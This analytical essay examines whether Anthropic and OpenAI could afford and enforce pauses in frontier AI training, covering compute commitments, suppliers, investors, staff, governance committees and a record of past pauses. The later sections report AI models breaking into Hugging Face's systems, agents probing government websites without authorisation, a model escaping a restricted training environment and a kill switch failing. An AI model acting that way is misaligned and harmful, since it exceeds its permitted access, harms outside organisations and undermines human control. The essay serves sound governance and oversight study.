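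Evaluators inside each company could still make a later halt more likely, because they could confirm that a rival had stopped. A promise to halt if a rival does is useless if nobody can tell whether the rival has.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published on November 30, called for a law that would include a speed limit on AI improving itself. For a set period, a company could not use a new leading model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Anthropic also delayed training its next model, though its safety policy did not require it to.

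Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day waiting period absurdly inadequate. If Anthropic released six more generations of Claude before reaching a dangerous one, a number Häggström considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought slowing to 85 was a fairer comparison.

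### Whether a lone pause would help

Anthropic says its promises are conditional because of competition. If one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

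Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slowed down, but each does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff, and the danger remains if a rival builds the same model a few weeks later.

The strength of this argument depends on how far behind the rivals are. If Anthropic paused for six months, a rival two months behind would lead for the last four, but a rival eight months behind would still trail when the pause ended. Anthropic accepts this logic, since it promises to delay when it has a clear lead. It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up an unconditional promise because of a problem it expected to have.

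Critics answer that the leader is partly responsible for the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's effort to lead on both capability and safety draws others into racing on both, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, but less powerfully than leading. Rivals also learn from the leader's models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from.

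Willison (2026) suggested that the top company could act alone by letting everyone else use its best model while refusing to use that model for its own research on stronger AI, in which case "the frontier doesn't advance". Willison does not want a slowdown and was testing whether Anthropic meant what it said. The proposal works only while nobody overtakes the leader, or if whoever does accepts the same rule. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much weaker version of this proposal.

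Other critics object to Anthropic judging the question at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument therefore both favor continuing, so an outsider cannot easily tell which one determined its decision.

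The argument against one company pausing alone is strongest for an open-ended stop, which could permanently give a competitor the lead. It is much weaker for a release delay or a training pause of a few weeks. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run suggests that a leading company can withstand a short delay.

Trustees voting on a risk report that relied on this argument would need to know how large the company's lead was and how careful its rivals were. The policy requires such a report to compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors, but the comparison would come from managers who had already decided to go ahead. The trustees could ask for an outside review, but the reviewers might know little about work inside OpenAI or Google.

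## What a halt costs and who pushes back

A company that stops training still has to pay its bills. Anthropic orders computing power years ahead and must pay for much of it even if it goes unused. On November 10, the company put its computing commitments at $900.9 billion, stretching to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

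Anthropic also has an unusual amount of cash. Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale alongside it. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion already on hand, which would bring the total to about $248 billion. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that even at the end of June, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash.

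### Anthropic's bill for a training pause

Suppose Anthropic had paused training in October 2026, the start of the year for which it has published a figure. The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Anthropic starts with $248 billion and raises no new money. (Mowshowitz gives no date for the $131 billion, which probably describes the end of June.)
- It pays its commitments evenly over the year, so 90 days cost a quarter of $70.7 billion. It buys no other computing power, and suppliers grant no discounts.
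- Other costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $5.7 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives revenue of $17.0 billion and a loss of $567 million, which implies total costs of $17.5 billion. The $5.7 billion is what remains after subtracting $2.0 billion of donation charges that used no cash and the $9.9 billion spent on computing, a figure from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*.
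- In the steady case, revenue stays at $17.0 billion a quarter. In the falling case, it drops by a fifth every quarter, to $13.6 billion in the first and $6.9 billion in the fourth.
- Customers pay on time, and taxes and interest are small enough to ignore.

| $ billion | 90 days, steady revenue | 90 days, falling revenue | One year, steady revenue | One year, falling revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
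| Commitments | 17.7 | 17.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Other costs | 5.7 | 5.7 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| Revenue | 17.0 | 13.6 | 67.8 | 40.0 |
| Cash used | 6.4 | 9.8 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Cash left | 241.6 | 238.2 | 222.5 | 194.7 |

Anthropic could pay for any of these pauses. Even if customers paid nothing for a year, it would use $93.3 billion, less than the $117 billion it expects to keep from the listing and the private sale combined.

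The $70.7 billion may understate a full year's spending on computers. Cape Fear Advisors broke down a slightly earlier total of $69.8 billion, with $45.8 billion going to longer-term suppliers and $4.3 billion to conditional or cancellable deals. The remaining $20 billion or so appears to be the cost of renting from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI until the earliest dates Anthropic can leave. Staying until September 2027 would add perhaps $15 billion. A company that had stopped training would have good reason to leave, though it could afford to stay.

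An open-ended stop is different because the commitments grow. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of them before the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year. If revenue and other costs held steady, the cash would run out in late 2030. If revenue fell as in the table and then stayed at its low point, the cash would run out around the middle of 2029. Both dates assume that Anthropic could not cancel anything, which is too pessimistic. About $213.8 billion of an earlier total of $895.4 billion was conditional or could be terminated, and nearly all of that $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027.

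Anthropic would owe most of this bill even without a pause, since the $70.7 billion is due whether or not it trains a new model. A pause would cost it the revenue it would otherwise have gained. Cape Fear Advisors set out two scenarios for the next four quarters, with revenue of $81.7 billion if growth slows and $193.6 billion if it continues at the third quarter's pace. If revenue instead held steady for the year, Anthropic would give up between $14 billion and $126 billion compared with those scenarios. Anthropic would not need that money to survive the year, but its investors and employees are counting on it.

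### OpenAI's thinner cushion

OpenAI is private, so its figures are rougher. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Its adjusted costs were therefore about $20.9 billion.

If costs and revenue stayed the same, OpenAI would use about $10.9 billion during a 90-day training pause and $43.6 billion during a year's pause. If revenue fell by a fifth each quarter, the figures would be $12.9 billion and $60 billion. OpenAI would lose most of this money even if it kept training. Costs may also rise because of OpenAI's computing commitments, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put at about $750 billion in September.

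Anthropic could pay for a year's pause with money it has already raised, but OpenAI would probably need more from investors. OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, a target it had already lowered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that valuation, it could raise $60 billion by selling a little under 5% of the company. If the pause halved the valuation, it would have to sell about 9%, and some investors might refuse to buy until training resumed.

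So OpenAI's SSC has the clearer right to stop a release, but the company it oversees is less able to afford a long halt.

### Suppliers

Zinner (2026) found in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require minimum payments "regardless of actual usage". These total at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft by May 2033, about $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033 on Rijo's updated figure, and $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036. Anthropic can end an agreement only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

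These terms entitle the suppliers to their money. If Anthropic stopped paying, they could sue and perhaps cut off its computers. But no published term obliges Anthropic to use the computers for training, so a pause would not break the contracts as long as the payments continued. (The company blacked out large parts of the agreements before filing them.)

SpaceXAI can do more, because Musk could take away a large amount of Anthropic's computing power. SpaceXAI will charge about $3.1 billion a month once all its computers are running, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Either company can cancel one agreement on 90 days' notice from January 2027 and the other from March. Losing that computing power would hurt customers even if Anthropic had stopped training.

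SpaceXAI would lose revenue by leaving, however. Cape Fear Advisors notes that an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. It also expects that SpaceXAI would be the first supplier Anthropic dropped, because its computers cost more than the long-term alternatives. During a training pause, the cancellation right would probably be worth more to Anthropic than to Musk.

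Rijo reports that an agreement for up to $42 billion lets Anthropic pay the rent on Broadcom's equipment with notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt every quarter, so after a year $1 billion of rent would become a debt of about $1.09 billion at the lower rate or $1.14 billion at the higher one. This is an expensive way to pay for a pause, but it would let Anthropic keep more of its cash.

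Suppliers could apply further pressure only by threatening to offer worse terms on the next contract or to give scarce chips to rivals first. These threats could work because Anthropic will need more computing power after any temporary pause. Nick Patience wrote in an online note on the day trading began that the big cloud companies have "considerable say" over Anthropic's costs because they own most of its capacity. But Zinner cautions that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure the company.

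The suppliers also have different interests. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, competes with it through Gemini, and owned 13.4% of it after the offering, a stake worth about $200 billion at the listing price. A pause would win customers for Gemini but probably lower the value of that stake, so Google might not push very hard for or against one.

Some smaller suppliers are in a weaker position than Anthropic. Patience reports that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline for leasing a building, and that up to $44.6 billion of business with Nscale depends on financing nobody has found yet. These suppliers need lenders to believe that Anthropic will keep paying, and news of an open-ended halt might scare lenders away. That would make it easier for Anthropic to get out of the contracts, but harder to restart quickly.

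### Financing with conditions

Three suppliers have also promised money that Anthropic can draw only if it meets certain conditions:

- Google has up to $10 billion left to provide. It can defer payment if Anthropic misses targets for revenue over the previous twelve months.
- Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.
- AMD has up to $2.5 billion left, which depends on the delivery and use of its chips.

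A training pause would affect each one differently. Google's targets are based on sales over twelve months, so a fall in revenue would take time to show up. Even in the falling-revenue example, Anthropic would take in $40 billion during the year of the pause, more than in the year to September 2026, because it was much smaller at the start of that year. But Anthropic blacked out the targets in the filed contract. If they rise steeply, as targets for a fast-growing company usually do, Google could still defer the money.

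Amazon's money depends on computing capacity, so a pause would not block it as long as new computers kept arriving. If Anthropic used the pause to slow its orders, it would reach its capacity milestones later. AMD's payments also depend on Anthropic putting the chips to use, which it could still do during a pause by serving customers.

If all three withheld everything, Anthropic would lose access to $27.5 billion, about 11% of its cash, but could still pay for a year's pause. The conditions would matter more in the third or fourth year of an open-ended stop, when Anthropic would be short of money and unable to show rising sales.

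### Customers

Many of the businesses that pay Anthropic according to use can cut back or end their contracts with little or no notice. Businesses that pay this way provided about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of June, customers had committed by contract to about $10.8 billion of future business, less than two months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

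A customer with a contract can insist on the service it bought, but a training pause leaves that service running. A release delay is riskier if salespeople have promised the new model by a certain date, since a customer might then claim a refund or damages. No ordinary customer can make Anthropic train or release a model that the customer's contract does not mention.

Customers can push back mainly by switching to a better model, but evidence from the third quarter suggests that they would not all do so at once. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared badly with rivals' that quarter, when OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47%, though this was slower than in the previous quarter, when it more than doubled. Falling behind seems to slow growth before it reduces revenue, so revenue might well hold up during a 90-day pause. A fall as large as the one in the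 table would be more plausible after a year without a new model.

A pause might even please some customers at first. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those using ChatGPT. If Anthropic could switch its training computers to serving customers, it could relax those limits and sell more access to its existing models.

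### Employees

Employees can legally resign, but they cannot overrule the board. If engineers kept training a model after an order to stop, the company could dismiss them. Their strongest option is to threaten to leave together, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Anthropic's employees also have a formal vote in some disputes over the Trust's directors.

Many Anthropic employees own shares, which gives them a reason to oppose a long halt. An employee with 20,000 shares held about $1.8 million at the closing price on November 20 and would lose almost $600,000 if the price fell by a third. Staff at a private company can tell themselves that a drop in value is temporary or hypothetical, but Anthropic's employees can now check the share price every day.

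Other employees push the opposite way. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

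Resigning over safety draws public attention and can warn trustees or directors about problems that managers have played down. But it also removes an employee who might have supported a halt. Rijo reports that Anthropic employees lose their special voting stock if they join a competitor, so a worried researcher who moves to another AI developer cannot vote to support the trustees if the founders ask the staff to overrule them.

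Employees who resign can also add to the competition. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020, partly because of disagreements over safety, and founded Anthropic, now its main rival. A threat to resign is probably more useful to a cautious board than the resignation itself. If 50 senior safety researchers said they would leave unless training stopped, managers would have to weigh losing them against losing the employees who wanted to continue.

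### Investors

Anthropic's public stockholders can sue under the public-benefit rules and vote their Class A shares, but they cannot outvote the founders. They can also sell their shares. If the share price falls, Anthropic keeps the money it raised in the listing, but its stock becomes less attractive as pay and any new shares it issues raise less money.

If a training pause made investors doubt Anthropic's expected growth, its shares could fall sharply even though the company had plenty of cash. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Reuters that much of that growth was already in the share price. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 8.5% on the second, during a wider sell-off over the cost of AI infrastructure (Radar Digital, *Anthropic closes US$ 93.5 billion IPO and shares fall 8.5%*, 2026).

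Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the offering price. A one-third fall would reduce that by $500 billion, more than nine times the cash used in the worst year in the table. This gap helps explain why a halt the company could easily afford might still meet fierce opposition.

OpenAI's investors can apply more direct pressure because the company loses money and still needs capital. They cannot order it to resume training, and its directors are not allowed to consider stockholders' profits in safety decisions, but investors can refuse to fund the next round. They could also legally promise $30 billion "once the new model is back on schedule," and the directors could honestly decide that OpenAI needs the money to serve its mission.

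### Rivals

A rival can offer jobs to a paused company's employees, though it has no legal power over the pause itself. California, where both companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's rule on voting stock is a mild deterrent, because an employee who leaves loses votes but keeps ordinary shares.

Researchers who want to build the strongest models might leave during a six-month pause even if their pay did not change. A company can keep some of them by paying bonuses to those who stay and by giving them work on safeguards or on testing and improving its existing products. Anthropic could afford generous bonuses, but they would increase OpenAI's losses.

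Hiring away a whole team, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023, would be harder to prevent. Microsoft now sells computing power to Anthropic and owns shares in both companies, so hiring away either company's team would damage its own investment. Meta or SpaceXAI would have less to lose. If a halt became open-ended, a rival could hire the researchers, gain much of what they know, and continue similar work under weaker oversight.

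### Paying for a pause in advance

Sharma, who sits on an international committee for AI standards, proposed in October that boards prepare for these pressures before a crisis. The proposal has three parts:

- The board states who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers one, what must change before work resumes and who can override it.
- The finance chief works out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The estimate should cover computing bills, duties to customers, cash, forecasts given to investors, and pay.
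- If managers bypass a safeguard, they must report it promptly to a board committee and correct the problem, and anyone who acted without permission faces clear consequences.

Sharma describes 90 days as a stress test of whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis, not as a standard length for every pause. Sharma also argues that a board paying only for speed "has already tilted the decision".

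Anthropic has adopted part of the first idea. Its safety policy specifies who decides on development and deployment, but does not specify what happens if managers, the board and the Trust disagree. OpenAI has gone further on releases, which the SSC can halt, but it is unclear whether it has gone further on training.

Anthropic comes closest to having the money for a halt. It would easily pass Sharma's 90-day test, using between $6.4 billion and $9.8 billion on the assumptions above. In December 2025 Amodei said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. That caution would also help during a pause. But Anthropic has told investors only that it will use the money from its listing for general purposes, including computing, and no public document sets any of it aside for a halt. Managers could have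 committed the money to new data centers by the time the trustees wanted a pause.

OpenAI, which has the greater need for such a reserve, hasn't announced one either. A reserve of ten or fifteen billion dollars that managers could spend only during a halt would let the SSC delay a model or ask for a short training pause without making the company depend on its next funding round. The Foundation could ask for this reserve, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board and would have to approve the cost there.

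The third part has seen the least visible progress. Anthropic's anonymous reporting channel and California's fines cover some of it, but neither company has publicly said that an executive would lose a bonus or a job for going ahead without a required approval. Such a rule would require few resources and would give managers a personal reason to wait for an answer.

The proposal would be stronger if it also covered supply contracts. Before signing the next large order, Anthropic or OpenAI could ask for the right to postpone payments during a safety pause, or to rent unused computers to someone else. Suppliers would charge for this, perhaps heavily. But a right to postpone payments would help most with an open-ended stop, which even Anthropic's cash could not cover indefinitely. Renting out the computers could backfire, because the most likely tenant would be another AI company, which might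 use them to train the kind of model the paused company had judged too dangerous to build.

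## Pauses and delays that have happened, and who ordered them

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have stopped training for as long as 90 days. But both have held back finished models, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice between July and October 2026. The companies presented nearly all of these pauses and delays as their own decisions. The only ones known to have come from a governing body are release delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) requested.

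### The SSC's two formal requests

For a long time, outsiders could not tell whether the SSC had ever used its power. Around the time of the October 2025 restructuring, its chair, Zico Kolter, said it could request delays "until certain mitigations are met". SecurityWeek reported that he declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

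Kolter testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that many other times, the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed a model, and that the committee had met no pushback.

Kolter's quoted testimony leaves out which models the SSC delayed, for how long and why. The SSC dates from May 2024, so it made both requests in the two years before he testified. Neither request can have been for one of the summer 2026 delays.

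His mention of a "final review" suggests that OpenAI normally waits for the committee before releasing a model. If so, the committee can delay a release just by asking a question that takes time to answer. A member without the votes for a halt might still delay the release a week or two by asking for another test.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers fully accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for short delays that managers would have agreed to anyway. Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the SSC can delay a release when managers cooperate, but it does not show what Altman would do if the committee blocked a model he badly wanted to sell.

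### Models the companies held back themselves

Both companies held models back before the SSC or the Trust existed. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November. Anthropic trained the first Claude in 2022 and used it for research before putting it on sale in March 2023.

In July 2025 Altman announced another delay, of a model that anyone could download and run. It was the second postponement in a few weeks, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and that the model could not be "pulled back" once it was out. OpenAI released it on August 5. The July delay could be one of the two that the SSC requested, but Altman presented it as the company's own choice.

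In Anthropic's best-known case, the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Anthropic gave it to selected organizations so they could secure their own software. OpenAI chose a tiered release for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model that month.

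On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The public had waited about two months for a model of this strength. Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The caution had some basis. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic also seems to have been able to afford the wait, because its revenue more than doubled that quarter. Withholding a model may help a company's reputation, since customers will assume that a product too dangerous for the public must be very good.

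Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer probably made this decision, as the company's safety policy provides. The directors chosen by the Trust made up a majority of the board for part of those two months, but it is unclear whether they or the trustees had any say in it.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

OpenAI's staff had two chances to stop its tests before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026: when responders noticed suspicious activity on June 27, and before testing resumed on July 7. It is not publicly known who approved resuming the tests, or whether anyone consulted the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

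OpenAI learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, so the SSC could not have known before then. By July 21, OpenAI was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new security controls (OpenAI, 2026). On July 24, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 28, OpenAI promised to go over the finished review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

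The committee was therefore briefed within days of OpenAI identifying the cause. The briefing does not show that OpenAI sought the committee's approval, and OpenAI has not said that the committee voted on anything.

OpenAI first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited form of this work, then reviewed the rest case by case. It also deactivated and encrypted an unreleased prototype that had taken part in the attack, and restricted researchers' access to it. Shutting down the prototype may be the most complete halt either company has described, although OpenAI had never planned to sell it.

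On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release. The SSC may or may not have asked for the delay.

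OpenAI gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

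OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not say how much money they cost. It did estimate that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and this extra computing is still needed after the pause.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, once its new safety and security requirements were in place. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the critical level, and it judged the safeguards good enough for release. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). That was 27 days after OpenAI announced the pause, but the company had not published a release date, so outsiders can't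 say how late the model was.

In its posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1, OpenAI attributed these decisions to "we" and never mentioned the SSC. Altman or his delegate had the authority to make the final decision on safeguards. The SSC's approval right may also have covered the restart, but it is not known whether OpenAI asked for approval.

OpenAI did explain who should stop work in future emergencies. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The SSC, a committee of part-time directors, could hardly meet that quickly, so the people on call now matter more when a danger develops in hours. The committee could still decide whether work should resume.

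### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again four weeks after restarting its largest run. It made the decision hours after disclosing on September 25 that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

OpenAI's incident report linked the pause to a research model's escape from a restricted training environment on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported that a kill switch had failed, a problem that could prevent a company from carrying out an order to halt.

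A Reuters report published by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the escape to September 2 instead. On that timeline, OpenAI would have waited more than three weeks before pausing, rather than the roughly five days implied by TechSpot's later date. TechSpot's date is probably correct, since it comes from the incident report and Reuters may have dropped a zero.

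OpenAI set no end date for the stop, saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It resumed on October 1, about six days later, after tightening security and barring internet access during the training of its most advanced models. OpenAI could end the stop that quickly because it had ordered the stop itself and also decided when the condition had been met.

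On October 22, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. It expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge.

During the September pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorized behavior.

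Researchers' objections helped bring about this delay, whereas in 2023 OpenAI's staff had forced the board to reverse a decision. The company also had an outside reason to look careful, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) took part.

### The cases side by side

Anthropic has described fewer pauses. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic published an account of three such incidents on July 30, but it is unclear whether it paused any work in response. Its only known training halt is the postponement of its next model in late 2026.

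The table covers cases since the SSC's creation. Kolter reported no resistance to the committee's requests, and no resistance from managers or staff is publicly known in the other cases.

| What stopped | How long | Who ordered it | Known cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases, on two occasions before mid-May 2026 | Not disclosed | The SSC, by formal request | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
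| OpenAI's downloadable model, summer 2025 | Several weeks | Altman announced it | Not disclosed | Release on August 5, 2025 |
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About two months, until a similar model came out | Probably Anthropic's management | Some lost sales, amount unknown | Safeguarded model of the same class on June 9 |
| OpenAI research runs with code or internet tools, July 2026 | Varied | OpenAI, which briefed the SSC on its new controls | Slower research | Work resumed case by case |
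| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, summer 2026 | Two weeks | OpenAI, no person or body named | "Great cost and delays" across the summer's security work | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's largest training run, summer 2026 | Until August 28; start date unclear | OpenAI, no person or body named | Part of the same costs | Restart under new requirements |
| Release of Astra, August 2026 | Up to 27 days from the announcement | OpenAI, no person or body named | Not disclosed | Phased release from September 3 |
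| OpenAI's most advanced training, testing and internal use, September 2026 | About six days | OpenAI, no person or body named | Not disclosed | Training resumed on October 1 without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | OpenAI, after researchers raised concerns | Not disclosed | Still on hold on September 29 |
| Training of Anthropic's next model, late 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic, no person or body named | Not disclosed | Unclear |

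### Whether a board has overruled managers

None of these cases shows a governing body imposing a halt that management opposed. The SSC's two formal requests come closest, but according to Kolter, management did not resist them.

The public record is limited, however. The two requests are the only known cases of a governing body ordering a delay, and they became public only because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit. No trustee or director of Anthropic is known to have given similar testimony. The SSC may have requested more delays since May 2026.

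A board can also force a delay without leaving any public trace. Suppose Kolter had told Altman in August that the committee would block Astra until its safeguards were stronger, and Altman had agreed to wait. OpenAI could still have published the same statements. Managers have good reason to present a delay as their own idea, and a committee that wants their cooperation may let them.

A long dispute would be harder to hide. In November 2023, the pressure on OpenAI's board to take Altman back was in the news within a day, and the Wall Street Journal reported the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra before any other outlet. If the SSC had stopped a major model for months against Altman's wishes, employees, investors or customers would probably have told someone. The lack of such reports is therefore fairly good evidence against a long, bitter dispute, but very weak evidence about disputes that ended in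 a week.

The record is even less complete for halts that a governing body could have ordered but did not. The most important case is OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7. If the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew about the earlier warnings and let the tests go ahead, its members misjudged the danger or were unwilling to act. If nobody told them, managers had left the committee unable to use its power. As of September, OpenAI had not said whether the committee knew about the warnings.
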